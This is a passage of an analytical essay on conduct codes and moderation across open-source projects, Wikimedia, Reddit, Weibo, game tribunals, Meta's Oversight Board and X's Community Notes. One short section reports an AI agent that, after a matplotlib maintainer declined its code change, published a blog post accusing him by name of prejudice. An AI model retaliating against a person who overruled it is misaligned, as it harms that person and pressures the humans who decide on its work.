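Rust, a programming language, had a similar breakdown in November 2021, when its whole moderation team resigned in protest at a core team that the moderators called "unaccountable to anyone but themselves". They said this had kept them from enforcing the code of conduct properly, but gave no details of any case. Unlike the NixOS moderators, who objected to interference, they objected that they could not hold the leaders to account.

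In 2023 Rust replaced its core team with a council to which each main team sends a member. The new rules also provide for reserve moderators, who belong to neither the council nor the moderation team and need the approval of both. They can review a case when the two bodies disagree, whereas NixOS had nobody in that position.

In Python, another programming language, the leaders and the conduct group agreed, but other contributors objected. In August 2024 the elected steering council followed the conduct group's recommendation and suspended a core developer, someone allowed to change the language itself, for three months. The notice did not name the developer, who soon identified himself. It listed the behaviour at issue, including writing 47 of the 177 posts in a discussion of proposed changes to the bylaws of the Python Software Foundation, the charity behind the language. Critics replied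 that posting often is not misconduct, and that the notice did not link to the remarks behind the other charges. The notice still gave the public more reasons than a line in the NixOS log.

Distrust had been building before that. In *Why I'm leaving discuss.python.org*, a thread on Python's forum, participants complained that moderators could delete posts without leaving a trace, and that it was hard to find out who sat on the conduct group. A former administrator of a Python mailing list recalled a vicious argument in which he had refused to ban anyone because he thought both sides had behaved equally badly. The people in charge banned one participant anyway, and the administrator never learned why. One contributor proposed that moderators publicly state what they removed and why whenever they remove a post. A moderator did not object to leaving a marker but insisted that some content, such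 as hate speech, had to be removed completely.

At mathlib, a library of mathematics that computers can check, the trouble was how close the people handling a complaint were to those involved. Chris Hughes resigned as a maintainer in 2024. A year later, in *Statement on my resignation as a maintainer*, Hughes (2025) gave a conduct issue as the main reason and said that the conduct team had not resolved it. He thought it a very bad idea for people close to those involved to handle a complaint, especially after warnings about the consequences of speaking out. He also asked the project to define the scope of its code of conduct, since much of what he complained of had happened outside its platforms.

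Floris van Doorn replied for the maintainers that several of them and the conduct team had tried to address his concerns. Van Doorn wrote that the project's platforms were not the place to "settle external disputes" and that the maintainers could do only so much.

A rule that involved people must step aside works only if enough uninvolved people remain. CNCF has paid staff, alternate members and money for outside investigators, yet every staff member withdrew from the 2023 case. A specialised project may have few people who know neither party. Hughes added that mathlib is the only reasonable choice for some fields of mathematics, so a member who falls out with its leaders has no good alternative. One participant suggested that no maintainer should enforce the code. That would stop the project's leaders from judging cases, but their friends could still do so.

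### When the contributor is a program

A code of conduct is written for people, who can explain themselves, apologise and be embarrassed. In 2026 the postmarketOS team learned that someone was automatically creating proposed changes and overwhelming the computers that test them. The team called this a potential denial-of-service attack (flooding a system until it is unusable), "even if not executed in bad faith". It asked the person for an explanation and blocked the account until the matter was settled.

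The effect on the machines was enough for the team to act without deciding whether anyone had meant harm. The team treated two reports about contributions made with AI more gently, pointing one contributor to the project's AI policy and leaving a message on the other's proposed change. It then began making the policy more prominent, because contributors may not know it exists.

In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, proposed a change to speed up some of the code in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned the change down because the project had set the task aside for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice and gatekeeping. It later posted an apology. An anonymous person who said they ran the agent denied telling it to attack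 him.

The agent's post is easy to judge. In the case of the gathering, CNCF's committee had ruled that accusing someone of bad intentions without any basis in fact is a violation, and that would apply to any author. Finding someone to hold responsible is harder. The agent published its attack on a blog outside the project, where many codes do not apply. A communication course or a cooling-off period would be pointless for a program, and its operator could return with a new account. CNCF had the same problem with a human offender in 2024, when someone used a fake Instagram account to send a hostile message to a community member's spouse. The committee found the message harassing but took no action because it could not identify the sender.

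Projects also have to decide who should write their rules for AI contributions. In April 2026, according to luj.fr's *Steering Committee Report* (2026) for that month, one member of the NixOS committee began drafting etiquette for AI use in the project's spaces. The blogger met a lot of resistance after saying that the subject belonged with the interim moderators. Meanwhile, the Nixpkgs core team had produced an initial policy on automation and AI for the software collection, and reported strong approval from people who otherwise disagreed. When that team disbanded in August, its responsibilities returned to the steering committee.

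## What happens when one code of conduct is set for many communities?

The Wikimedia Foundation hosts hundreds of communities, including Wikipedias in about 300 languages, whereas NixOS and Rust each had only one to govern. For most of their history, the Wikimedia communities each wrote their own rules on how editors should treat one another. In February 2021 the Foundation's board approved a minimum standard for all of them, the Universal Code of Conduct. Two earlier failures shaped the argument over it. The Foundation had punished an editor on English Wikipedia without involving the community, and the Croatian Wikipedia community had failed for years to deal with misconduct by its own administrators.

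### The Fram ban

On 10 June 2019 the Wikimedia Foundation banned an administrator called Fram from English Wikipedia for a year. It had banned 36 people from all its sites since 2012, but this was its first temporary ban, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Culture War Has Finally Come For Wikipedia*. Trust & Safety, the paid staff who deal with threats and abuse, made the decision. They did not say who had complained or what Fram had done, and they allowed no appeal.

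Wikipedia's *Community response to the Wikimedia Foundation's ban of Fram/Official statements* collects both sides' statements. Fram said staff had warned him in April 2018 about growing hostility, and again in March 2019 about two edits to another editor's articles. In the second message, as he quoted it, staff accepted that he had not meant to intimidate the other editor but asked him to leave her articles alone. He said the ban followed a single angry post about the Arbitration Committee. The Foundation said only that the case fell under the part of its terms of use on "harassing and abusing others".

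Fram thought his post was at most uncivil. Because the Foundation's staff kept their evidence private, other editors could not tell whether he and the Foundation disagreed about what he had done or about whether to call it harassment.

An administrator lifted the block. The Foundation restored it and took away that administrator's powers for 30 days. By the end of June, 18 administrators, two bureaucrats (editors who can grant administrator powers) and others had resigned their positions or stopped editing. The Arbitration Committee wrote to the Foundation's board that staff were enforcing norms of behaviour, which the community had always handled itself. The committee also admitted that it had struggled to protect victims while treating the accused fairly. At least four arbitrators were prepared to resign.

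The Foundation had a reasonable case for acting alone. It had promised complainants confidentiality, and even naming the offence could have let others identify them. Editors had begun guessing who they were. The committee was also one of Fram's main targets, so its members would have been judging someone who had attacked them. Jan Eissfeldt, who led Trust & Safety, added that some communities could not meet a minimum standard because of habit or resistance to it, and that victims had no safe way to report privately. His team opened a case for only about a tenth of the requests it received, and took action in about 48 per cent of those cases.

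In early July the board backed a review by the Arbitration Committee and said that existing processes had failed to deal with "unblockables", editors whom nobody manages to sanction. Katherine Maher, the Foundation's chief executive, apologised for the distress and said that staff should have consulted communities before introducing temporary bans. The Foundation stopped using temporary bans until it had consulted communities.

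In September the arbitrators lifted the ban but left Fram without his administrator powers. He asked the community to restore them and withdrew the request a little over a day later, with 109 editors in favour and 122 against. In The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2019), an anonymous editor doubted that the community could make progress on harassment, "because one person's harassment is another's defending the encyclopedia". The newspaper's editors thought the case had left the problem of private complaints unsolved. Accused people need enough detail to defend themselves, but that detail can expose the person who complained.

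### Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011, a small group of administrators on Croatian Wikipedia gave articles a far-right slant and blocked editors who objected, according to *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023). By 2020, volunteers had gotten many of them removed from their posts, and the worst were banned. The Foundation's 2021 assessment called the takeover "project capture", by analogy with groups that take over a state's institutions.

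The assessment partly blamed a 2003 decision to have separate national editions for closely related languages, which gave nationalists a project of their own. That can't be the whole explanation, because Serbian Wikipedia was about the same size and age, faced similar threats and largely avoided the same problems. After interviewing members of both communities, the researchers proposed that three conditions combined in the Croatian case: the site was an attractive target, its early leaders were slow to share power, and its members relied more on personal ties than on formal rules. Two cases can't prove this, but the explanation fits NixOS, where informal arrangements broke down once people stopped trusting one another.

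A better local definition of harassment would have done little for the editors those administrators blocked, because the same administrators would have applied it. The blocked editors needed to be able to appeal to someone outside the project, which English Wikipedia's arbitrators had objected to in the Fram case.

### A code without a community vote

The Foundation was already planning a universal code when it banned Fram. The Signpost (2019) reported that a staff member described the plan in a video made the next day, and that editors complained sarcastically about having to learn of it from YouTube. The plan then became part of a wider strategy for Wikimedia's future, which volunteers had been discussing since 2018.

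Wikimedia staff appointed a committee of volunteers and employees in July 2020 to draft a Universal Code of Conduct. The committee wrote a first version in August and September, took comments for about a month, and revised the text for a week before sending it to the board. The board announced its approval on 2 February 2021. Wikimedia's *Universal Code of Conduct/Project* acknowledges that "neither the global community nor individual communities" had approved the code.

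No Wikimedia community may opt out of the Universal Code of Conduct. Projects can add stricter rules, but *Universal Code of Conduct/FAQ* says their policies should not fall below the code's basic standard. The best argument against having asked each community to ratify the code is that Croatian Wikipedia, under its old administrators, could have voted no. A single vote across all the projects would have avoided that problem, but the board did not hold one on the code itself. In April 2021 arbitrators from several projects wrote to the board asking for a vote, and the board later agreed to one on the guidelines for enforcing the code.

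### How the code defines harassment

Unlike the early versions of the Contributor Covenant, the Universal Code of Conduct defines harassment in general terms before listing examples. It covers behaviour intended mainly to intimidate, outrage or upset a person, and behaviour that would reasonably be seen as most likely to have that as its main outcome. Behaviour can count if it goes beyond what a reasonable person should have to tolerate in a "global, intercultural environment". Acts too minor to count on their own can become harassment if repeated.

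The first part depends on what the person meant and the second on the likely effect. Neither requires proof that anyone was upset. The Linux kernel's old code made the reader's discomfort decisive, whereas under this code an adjudicator has to judge the probable effect on a reasonable reader. The examples in this code use still other tests.

| Behaviour | What an adjudicator has to establish | Main test |
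|---|---|---|
| Insults | Name-calling, slurs, stereotypes or attacks on personal characteristics | The act itself |
| Publishing private information | That the person did not explicitly consent | The act itself |
| Sexual harassment | That the offender knew, or reasonably should have known, that the attention was unwelcome | Knowledge |
| Threats | A suggestion of violence, unfair embarrassment or needless litigation, made to win an argument or control someone | Purpose |
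| Hounding | Following someone around a project and repeatedly criticising their work, mainly to upset or discourage them | Intent |
| Trolling | Deliberate disruption, or posting in bad faith to provoke | Intent |

Whether Fram's edits to the other editor's articles count as harassment depends on the test used. If he did not mean to intimidate her, as staff accepted, the edits were not hounding. They could still be harassment under the general definition if their most likely main outcome was to upset her. Fram's defenders could answer that the main outcome of correcting an article is a better article, and that anyone who patrols new pages will correct the same people repeatedly. But an editor who keeps finding the same critic at work on her articles might reasonably feel driven out, even if every correction is right. The code sets out the tests but doesn't specify how many corrections are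 too many.

A test based on intent protects people who check others' work, and an encyclopedia needs that checking. But the test is hard to apply when the accused denies meaning any harm, and a skilled bully can point to a real error as justification. A test based on likely effect avoids guessing at motives but requires agreement about what a reasonable person would tolerate. Such agreement is difficult within one community and harder across hundreds, and the FAQ acknowledges that the code "may not fit into all cultural contexts".

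### Two votes on enforcement

Editors voted on the enforcement guidelines from 7 to 21 March 2022. About 2,300 took part, and about 59 per cent were in favour. Wikimedia's *Universal Code of Conduct/Drafting committee* records that a committee of the board still asked for revisions based on the voters' comments. The board committee wanted plainer language, a second look at compulsory training and at requiring people to affirm the code, and a better balance between protecting victims and hearing the accused.

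In a second vote in January 2023, about 76 per cent of roughly 3,100 voters supported the guidelines, and the board approved them that March. The revisions probably raised support, but several hundred more people voted the second time, so some of the increase may have come from a change in who voted. Only a small share of the people who edit Wikimedia's sites took part in either vote.

The objection about the right to be heard produced the clearest change. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Universal Code of Conduct/Enforcement guidelines* now give accused people "access to the particulars of the alleged violation" unless that would endanger the person who reported it or others. This provision uses "shall", which the guidelines' glossary lists as a binding verb. The chance to answer the evidence is weaker, since parties will only "usually" have it.

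This might not have helped Fram, because the exception covers the reason staff gave for telling him so little. The people handling a case also decide whether the exception applies, so an accused editor has to trust their judgement of a danger he can't examine. Appeals have improved more, because a committee can now review some of the Foundation's sanctions, whereas Fram had no appeal.

The Foundation provides translation help for people making reports where possible and necessary, but if a translation of the guidelines differs from the English, the central committee must follow the English. Having one official text prevents the same rule from meaning different things on different sites, but an editor could follow a faulty translation in good faith and still break the official rule.

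Voters worried about local autonomy even though the 2022 draft already said that communities should make decisions for themselves whenever possible. Under the approved version, Trust & Safety handles threats of physical violence, and existing local bodies handle violations on a single site. Training is for people who want to take part in enforcement. Those who must confirm that they will follow the code include the Foundation's staff and the boards of affiliated groups, but not ordinary administrators.

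The revisions did least about the code's vague wording, since its text was not up for a vote. The FAQ describes one line, which tells editors to consider what is best for the community as well as themselves, as "very broad". It says that most projects have more detailed policies and that the line is only a fallback where none exists. This is a fair defence on English Wikipedia, which has many pages of conduct rules. But on a small project the fallback may be the only rule, and there may be only a few administrators to interpret it.

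The guidelines also describe a reporting tool in which people would state how the behaviour breaks the code and "who or what has been harmed". This separates two questions that were treated as one in the glibc argument. A person could report a breach without claiming that it harmed anyone in particular, and whoever handles the report would know which claim needed evidence.

### The coordinating committee

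The guidelines created a Universal Code of Conduct Coordinating Committee, known as the U4C, as a last resort when a local community fails to enforce the code. In early 2024 nearly 75 per cent of 1,746 voters approved its charter. Kolbe, Bri and sawyer-mcdonell (2024) reported in *Universal Code of Conduct Coordinating Committee Charter ratified* that some hoped it would make administrators more accountable. Others feared for the independence of local projects, or expected more bureaucracy, abuse of the rules and political bias.

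The committee can investigate when a community can't or won't enforce the code, or keeps making decisions that conflict with it. It hears appeals from communities with no local body to hear them, and gives the final interpretation of the code when needed. Its members can read deleted pages and see some users' IP addresses on every Wikimedia site, so they don't have to rely on local administrators for evidence.

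Wikimedia's Universal Code of Conduct Coordinating Committee must reject cases that are not mainly about breaches of the code or its enforcement. It can suggest amendments to the code but cannot change it or make policy. It ranks equally with the Arbitration Committee, so an editor cannot expect it to rehear a case merely because they lost on English Wikipedia. Earlier rulings count only as far as they are still relevant. This is sensible, since a ruling about one language community might fit another badly, but it also makes the next decision harder to predict.

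Wikimedia has had difficulty filling the seats on its Universal Code of Conduct Coordinating Committee. In the first election, in 2024, 37 candidates ran for 16 seats and 1,300 people voted, according to Wikimedia's *Universal Code of Conduct/Coordinating Committee/Election/2024/Results*. Voters could oppose candidates as well as support them, and only seven candidates won seats. The committee called a special election that July. On 30 November 2025 it still had eight voting members, according to Wikimedia's *Universal Code of Conduct/Coordinating Committee*. Two were from English Wikipedia and two from German Wikipedia, while the seats for Latin America and the Caribbean, Sub-Saharan Africa, and Central and East Europe were vacant.

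The last of these is the region that includes Croatia. A committee without a member from there could still investigate another captured project in the region, but it would have to depend on translations and outsiders' accounts of local politics. The administrators under investigation could also more easily dismiss its findings as foreign interference.

### Has a common minimum worked?

If a case like Fram's arose now, it would probably go to the Arbitration Committee, as the protesters wanted. The accused would have a stronger claim to know the charges, and the arbitrators would have a definition of harassment to apply. But the code would not remove the conflict of interest that led staff to keep Fram's case from the committee. Under the guidelines, each body should have a policy on when members step aside, but that does not help much when the whole committee is the target of the alleged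 harassment.

A case like Croatian Wikipedia's could now go to the coordinating committee. The code forbids administrators to abuse their position and forbids systematically manipulating articles to favour one interpretation of the facts, so the committee could act on either breach without deciding how Croatian history should be written in every article. Under the old arrangements, volunteers took about nine years to remove the people responsible.

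The Foundation also kept intervening directly after the board adopted the code. In September 2021 it banned seven people connected with Chinese Wikipedia from all its sites and removed the administrator powers of 12 others. In December 2022 it banned 16 contributors to the Arabic and Persian editions, including seven Arabic Wikipedia administrators, for what it called conflict-of-interest editing. The coordinating committee did not exist yet, and its volunteers might not be the right people for such cases anyway if a government could threaten editors or their families.

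The common minimum has worked best as a division of labour. Communities keep most decisions, paid staff handle the dangerous ones, and an elected committee now steps in when a community has failed. Enough voters accepted this arrangement to give it more legitimacy than the code had in 2021. It has done less to create a shared understanding of harassment. Projects with good rules were told that they would hardly need to change them, while projects without good rules must still decide what a reasonable person should put up with. Local interpretation works well when the people doing it are fair, but when they aren't, the standard depends on a committee with about half its seats vacant.

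## How do moderators, councils and juries decide cases that the rules leave open?

Wikimedia's code of conduct leaves someone to judge what a reasonable person should have to tolerate, and two sensible people can disagree about the same remark. Conduct committees seldom publish enough for outsiders to count how often that happens, but some communities on Reddit do. Reddit consists of thousands of forums called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators, who approve or remove what members write.

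### Disagreement in Reddit's moderation logs

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content, drawn from five years of public logs from 24 subreddits. It concludes that about one case in seven was disputed, meaning that two or more moderators made opposite decisions.

The one-in-seven figure is a share of decisions, so the share of cases that were disputed must be lower. About 578,000 decisions belonged to disputed cases, and each disputed case had at least two decisions. At most 289,000 cases were therefore disputed, or about 8 per cent of the 3.7 million comments in the logs.

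Few of the disputed cases seem to have been arguments between people. Many subreddits run bots that remove comments automatically, often for containing a listed word. In 87 per cent of disputed sequences a bot acted first and a human last, nearly always to restore something the bot had removed. Moderators could reverse some of these removals without arguing about what counts as harm. One bot deleted a joke about body fat because the writer had called himself a "europoor", which matched a filter for racism. Another deleted a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" were on a list meant to catch a banned topic.

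Two human moderators made opposite decisions in about 8 per cent of the disputed sequences, which would be fewer than one comment in a hundred. But elsewhere the paper reports that 54 per cent of the decisions in disputed cases came from cases that involved no bot, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. If the second figure is right, human moderators could have disagreed about as many as 4 per cent of comments.

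Some kinds of rule led to more disputes than others. Trolling accounted for almost 10 per cent of disputed cases but only 5 per cent of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment, publishing private information and brigading (members of one subreddit descending on another to disrupt or steer its discussions) also made up a larger share of disputed cases. Comments about suicide made up 1.5 per cent of disputed cases and hardly any of the undisputed ones. Rules on formatting and links caused few disputes. A moderator can see that a title is too long, but calling a comment trolling means deciding whether its author was sincere. These comparisons cover only a minority of the comments, because moderators or bots had recorded a usable reason for only about 594,000.

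A removal can be a bad decision even if nobody disputes it. In political subreddits, bots removed comments for words such as "idiot", including one from a person who was calling himself an idiot, and moderators rarely reversed these removals.

When one human moderator overruled another, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experienced moderators correcting newer ones. That may be true, but they treated the last decision in each case as the correct one, so whoever acted last was right by definition. Senior moderators may instead feel freer to overrule colleagues. The researchers also knew the joining dates of only 465 of the 783 human moderators.

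All 24 subreddits had chosen to publish their logs, and most deal with politics or other controversial subjects. The study included only subreddits with at least 500 disputed cases, which excluded quieter ones. It also discarded data from after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the figures describe moderation before language models could have affected it. The logs record only actions, so if two moderators argue in a private chat and then remove the comment together, the case looks undisputed. NixOS moderators, who had to involve several colleagues in every significant decision, would have left almost no trace of disagreement in such a log.

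Alipour and colleagues also tested whether six language models could predict the final decision from the subreddit's description, its rules and the comment. On a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing would score roughly 0.5, the best model scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had not disputed and about 0.51 on cases where humans had disagreed. The researchers suspect that better models would not help much, but this is less certain than they suggest, because the models did not see the rest of the conversation or the user's history, which moderators often check. A newer model given the same information as moderators might do much better.

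### Bodies that take the hard cases

A moderator with a difficult case usually decides alone or asks a colleague. Some companies have passed such cases to panels of users or outsiders, or asked them for advice. These companies include Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site; Riot Games, which publishes the online team game *League of Legends*; Twitter, now called X; and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

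| Body | Who sits | What they do | Do their rulings bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo's committees, under the 2012 rules | 21 volunteer users per case, or nine experts for false information | Judge personal attacks, harassment, impersonation, plagiarism, breaches of privacy and false information | Yes, in the cases the site sends them |
| *League of Legends* Tribunal | About 100 to 150 experienced players per case | Vote to punish or pardon a player whom others have reported | Guilty verdicts could lead to a ban |
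| Twitter's Trust and Safety Council | Outside organisations and specialists | Advise on policy | No |
| Reddit's moderator council | Volunteer moderators | Comment on the company's plans | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Paid part-time members, many of them lawyers | Decide appeals about particular posts and recommend policy | Yes on the post, no on policy |

In May 2012, Sina Weibo (2012) published rules for its committees of users. The site would handle obvious violations itself and send the rest to the committees, so in principle they received only the cases that the rules left open. Ordinary members had to be adults with a verified identity, an account older than 180 days, at least 100 posts and more than 50 followers. For each case, the system drew 21 of them at random, excluding anyone from the accused person's province. They had 72 hours to vote and give reasons.

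If at least 11 had voted and one side was ahead, the case was over. Otherwise the site drew a new panel and added its votes to the earlier ones. After three rounds without a result, the site treated the accused as innocent. This default protected the person who had posted, unlike Wikipedia's default for biographies, which protects the person written about.

The rules also removed any expert who had judged more than ten cases and had an "error rate" above 50 per cent, but they did not define an error. If an error meant voting against the majority, an expert who often disagreed with colleagues about what was harmful would lose the seat.

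In *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo's Community-driven Content Moderation System*, Zhao and Hu (2025) examined 11 million public cases from 2012 to 2021. Weibo chose which cases went to jurors, and it could also decide a report itself, dismiss it or leave it unanswered. Some frequent reporters seemed to be policing the site voluntarily, while others used reports to abuse people, sometimes in coordination. The jurors' votes were usually one-sided, and Zhao and Hu think the platform used them to endorse its final decisions. The jurors' written reasons suggested that they were losing motivation.

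Weibo in effect suspended the juries in 2014. Zhao and Hu could not establish why, but they note that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the government's internet regulator, was gaining power at the time. The jurors had never handled material that the state forbids, which the platform removed directly. When Weibo brought juries back in 2021, users had much less influence. *Boundaries of Speech in the Community's Eye* (Wang, Zhou and Chen, 2025), which uses a collection of 8,654 posts on which the new council had voted, calls it a form of "surrogate censorship".

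The *League of Legends* Tribunal took a player's case only after hundreds of reports over dozens of matches. Riot then chose up to five of those matches at random and showed reviewers the full chat, the scores and the complaints, with the players' names removed, and the majority decided the case, according to *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (2014). *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015) reports bans ranging from a week to permanent, and some professional players received suspensions that damaged their careers.

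Two features of the Tribunal probably made its verdicts look more certain than they were. Reviewers could skip difficult cases, so the people who voted on a case were those who had found it easy. Riot also ranked reviewers by an accuracy score. If accuracy meant agreeing with the majority, as seems likely, reviewers scored best by guessing how everyone else would vote.

Some online communities settle disputes without a panel. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) studies digital art commission groups, which use a livestream and a wager to settle accusations that an artist secretly used AI. This suits a question of fact, such as whether someone can draw, but it could not have settled whether the joke in the glibc manual was harmful.

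Advisory councils advise companies but make no decisions. Twitter set up its Trust and Safety Council in 2016 and consulted it on subjects such as harassment and child safety, then dissolved it by email in December 2022, shortly before a scheduled meeting. Reddit's council of moderators comments on some of the company's plans in advance. It did not prevent the protest of June 2023, when moderators closed thousands of subreddits because Reddit had raised its charges for outside software. Such councils give companies useful warnings, but if a company ignores their advice, the volunteers can only complain or leave.

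Meta funds its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, through a trust. This money lets panels of five members spend weeks on each of the few appeals they choose and publish the facts, the rule and their reasoning at length. These decisions give people who rely on precedent in later cases more to work with than the short summaries that CNCF publishes. Meta must carry out a ruling on a particular post unless that would break the law. It must respond to the board's policy recommendations but can reject them.

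Even the paid experts on Facebook's Oversight Board found some cases hard to decide. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely. The board upheld the suspension but objected that the rules did not provide for indefinite penalties, and told the company to choose a proper penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) note that a board with so many lawyers and judges treats its task as judicial review and limits its own powers. They add that experts may be tempted to take a middle position in controversial cases to protect their standing.

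### Whom people trust to decide

Whether people accept a ruling doesn't show whether it is right. Researchers have mostly measured acceptance, because disputes over what counts as harm have no established correct answers to check rulings against.

In 2020 Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang recruited 82 people to act as jurors in groups of six. In one version the jurors voted without talking to each other, and in another they talked in a chat room for at least four minutes first. A third version showed people the platform's own decision. More than half liked that version least, and participants rated the juries as fairer than the platform. They disagreed about whether a platform should have to obey a jury or could treat its verdict as advice. All of them had just served as jurors, so their views may differ from those of most users, who never will.

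Pan and colleagues asked bystanders instead. They collected 58 Facebook posts that might break rules on hate speech, misinformation or inciting violence, and chose nine, nearly all of them the ones that most divided a test group. Each of 93 American Facebook users then saw four decisions to remove a post or leave it up. The researchers had assigned each decision at random and attributed one to paid contractors, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of users. Participants learned only at the end that the decisions and their sources were invented.

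The researchers had expected participants to see juries as the most legitimate, but juries scored below expert panels. They summed each person's answers to five questions about trust, fairness and authority into a scale spanning 20 points. Expert panels scored about 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries, while contractors' scores were too close to the others to separate. Thirty per cent of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26 per cent that nobody would vet them properly. About half thought the algorithm was the most impartial of the four, though a third also called it the least trustworthy. One participant was also sceptical of the experts and asked what they were experts in.

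Whether people agreed with the decision mattered far more than who made it, and could shift the score by about 7.4 points, roughly four times the gap between the best and worst procedures. So a platform that replaces its contractors with a panel should expect only a small gain among people who think the panel got the case wrong.

In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) removed that effect by telling participants to suppose they disagreed with the decision. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023. Each person rated 20 imaginary panels that would decide whether online content was "harmfully misleading". The panels varied in who sat on them, their size, whether lay members had passed a news knowledge test, and whether members discussed the content.

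Specialists in the subject scored highest among the basic versions, at 4.17 on a scale from 1 to 7, and professional fact-checkers scored nearly as high. Three randomly chosen users of the platform scored about a point lower, and an algorithm scored slightly below them. The head of the social media company scored no higher than a coin flip.

Increasing a lay panel from three members to 30 improved its score, but increasing it to 3,000 brought no further gain. The knowledge test and discussion also helped. A nationally representative panel of 30 with both features scored 4.21, which was not statistically different from the score of experts who did not confer. Republicans rated the best lay panels above the best expert panels, while Democrats did the opposite. A company that picks either type will therefore disappoint part of its public, including people who never see a ruling they dislike.

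Weibo's 21-member panels were close to the size that Americans in the survey preferred, but their members were volunteers who voted separately and did not have to pass a test. An American survey can't show whether Weibo's users minded. The survey also described panels in the abstract, and Pan and colleagues had found that opinions depend heavily on particular decisions.

Juries also need to treat similar cases alike. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested this in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* by changing the names that jurors saw for one another, so the same group could judge a similar case again without realising they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion hardened whatever view the majority held at the start. If four members of a jury think a joke is harmful and two don't, the jury will tend to finish more certain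 than it began, and will do so again next time. This gives the minority's argument little chance. Yet combining groups' opinions without any discussion made the results less consistent.

*Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation* (Micek and Solovey, 2024) compared how moderation by a jury and by Reddit's appointed moderators affected readers. Liberals and conservatives used feeds of political posts for two weeks, with removals made by the moderators for some and by a jury of participants for others. The jury had no significant effect on how politically polarised users were, and the two groups had similar opinions of what they saw. Jurors of both political leanings found the system fair, though conservatives considered it a less legitimate use of a platform's power than liberals did. Two weeks is a short time to change anybody's politics, so the main lesson is that the jury did not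 visibly worsen readers' experience.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

A jury decides by majority, so the larger faction can impose its own idea of harm. Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) introduced as Birdwatch in January 2021, requires agreement across factions. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful or unhelpful. X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme and adopt a similar system.

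X does not ask volunteers about their politics. It works out their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes. The core of its published method treats each rating as a sum:

rating = *m* + *g* + *q* + (*v* × *w*)

Here *m* is the average rating across the whole system, and *g* is how generous the rater tends to be. The rater's viewpoint, *v*, is a position on a line, and *w* measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of that line. Finally, *q* is the note's remaining appeal, whatever the rater's viewpoint. The computer estimates these numbers together from all the ratings, and X publishes notes with a high enough *q*. If the viewpoint term can explain why people liked a note, their approval does little to raise *q*.

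Suppose ten people rate two notes, with "helpful" counted as 1 and "unhelpful" as 0. Eight raters have a viewpoint of +1 and two have a viewpoint of −1. The example leaves out *m* and *g* to keep the arithmetic short.

- All eight of the first group like note A, and both of the others reject it. So *q* + *w* = 1 and *q* − *w* = 0, which gives *q* = 0.5.
- Six of the eight like note B, and so do both of the others. So *q* + *w* = 0.75 and *q* − *w* = 1, which gives *q* = 0.875.

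Each note has eight votes out of ten, and a jury would approve both. If a note needs a score of 0.7, Community Notes publishes only note B. In practice, a note needs at least five ratings before X considers it, and the method holds back scores that depend on only a few people, so two raters would have less influence than in this example.

The test does not require a definition of "misleading", just as Wikipedia's notability test does not require a definition of harm. It also prevents a large faction from winning by numbers alone. But a dissenting group has influence only if its members have rated enough notes for the software to distinguish them from everyone else.

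### Caution or paralysis

Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, analysed about 1.8 million notes on X and found that raters had agreed on only 11.5 per cent, including notes they agreed were unhelpful. The other 88.5 per cent stayed at "needs more ratings", and X locks a note's status when it is two weeks old.

Defenders can call this caution. A note that wins over both sides carries more weight than one backed by a single side. A mistaken note would put a correction under a true statement, and earlier research that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite found that sharing falls by about half once a post carries a note. Many unpublished notes were also never eligible for display, because X does not publish notes arguing that a post is not misleading, however helpful people find them. Volunteers often write these to answer somebody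 else's note.

One argument that the scheme is paralysed is that notes arrive late. Posts received their first helpful note after a median of 15 hours and an average of nearly 66, by which time many people had already seen them. Disagreement has also grown with the number of contributors. Note writers mostly agreed when the scheme was small, but later, in about 69 per cent of cases where a post attracted several notes, they contradicted one another about whether it was misleading. And because a note appears only if the sides agree, a faction can protect a false claim by rating every correction unhelpful.

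Some of the disagreement concerns what a note is for. Since 2023 raters have been able to mark a note "not needed", meaning that the post expresses an opinion and makes no checkable claim. About two thirds of posts with notes involve this dispute over what counts as "misleading". Razuvayevskaya and colleagues expected these posts to end up with fewer published notes, but about 14 per cent of them had one, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. The objection therefore doesn't block publication, but it probably doesn't help either. Controversial posts attract more attention and more notes, so there are more chances that one will pass.

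The 11.5 per cent figure doesn't show whether the system is cautious or paralysed, because nobody knows how many of the notes deserved publication. It also combines notes that never received five ratings with notes that received plenty, but only from people with similar views. The study did not count these two groups separately, though they need different remedies. More volunteers or quicker requests for ratings would help the first group.

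When a note has already divided hundreds of raters along the usual lines, X's Community Notes process is better described as paralysed. Some researchers doubt, with good reason, that the method can ever deal with the most polarised posts, since it publishes nothing until the polarisation eases. Waiting is a sensible default when the alternative is one faction labelling the other's opinions, but a poor one when a false accusation against a named person is spreading, because X adds no warning while the raters disagree. Under Wikipedia's policy on living persons, editors would remove the accusation first and argue about it afterwards.

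## Whose judgement of harm is left out?

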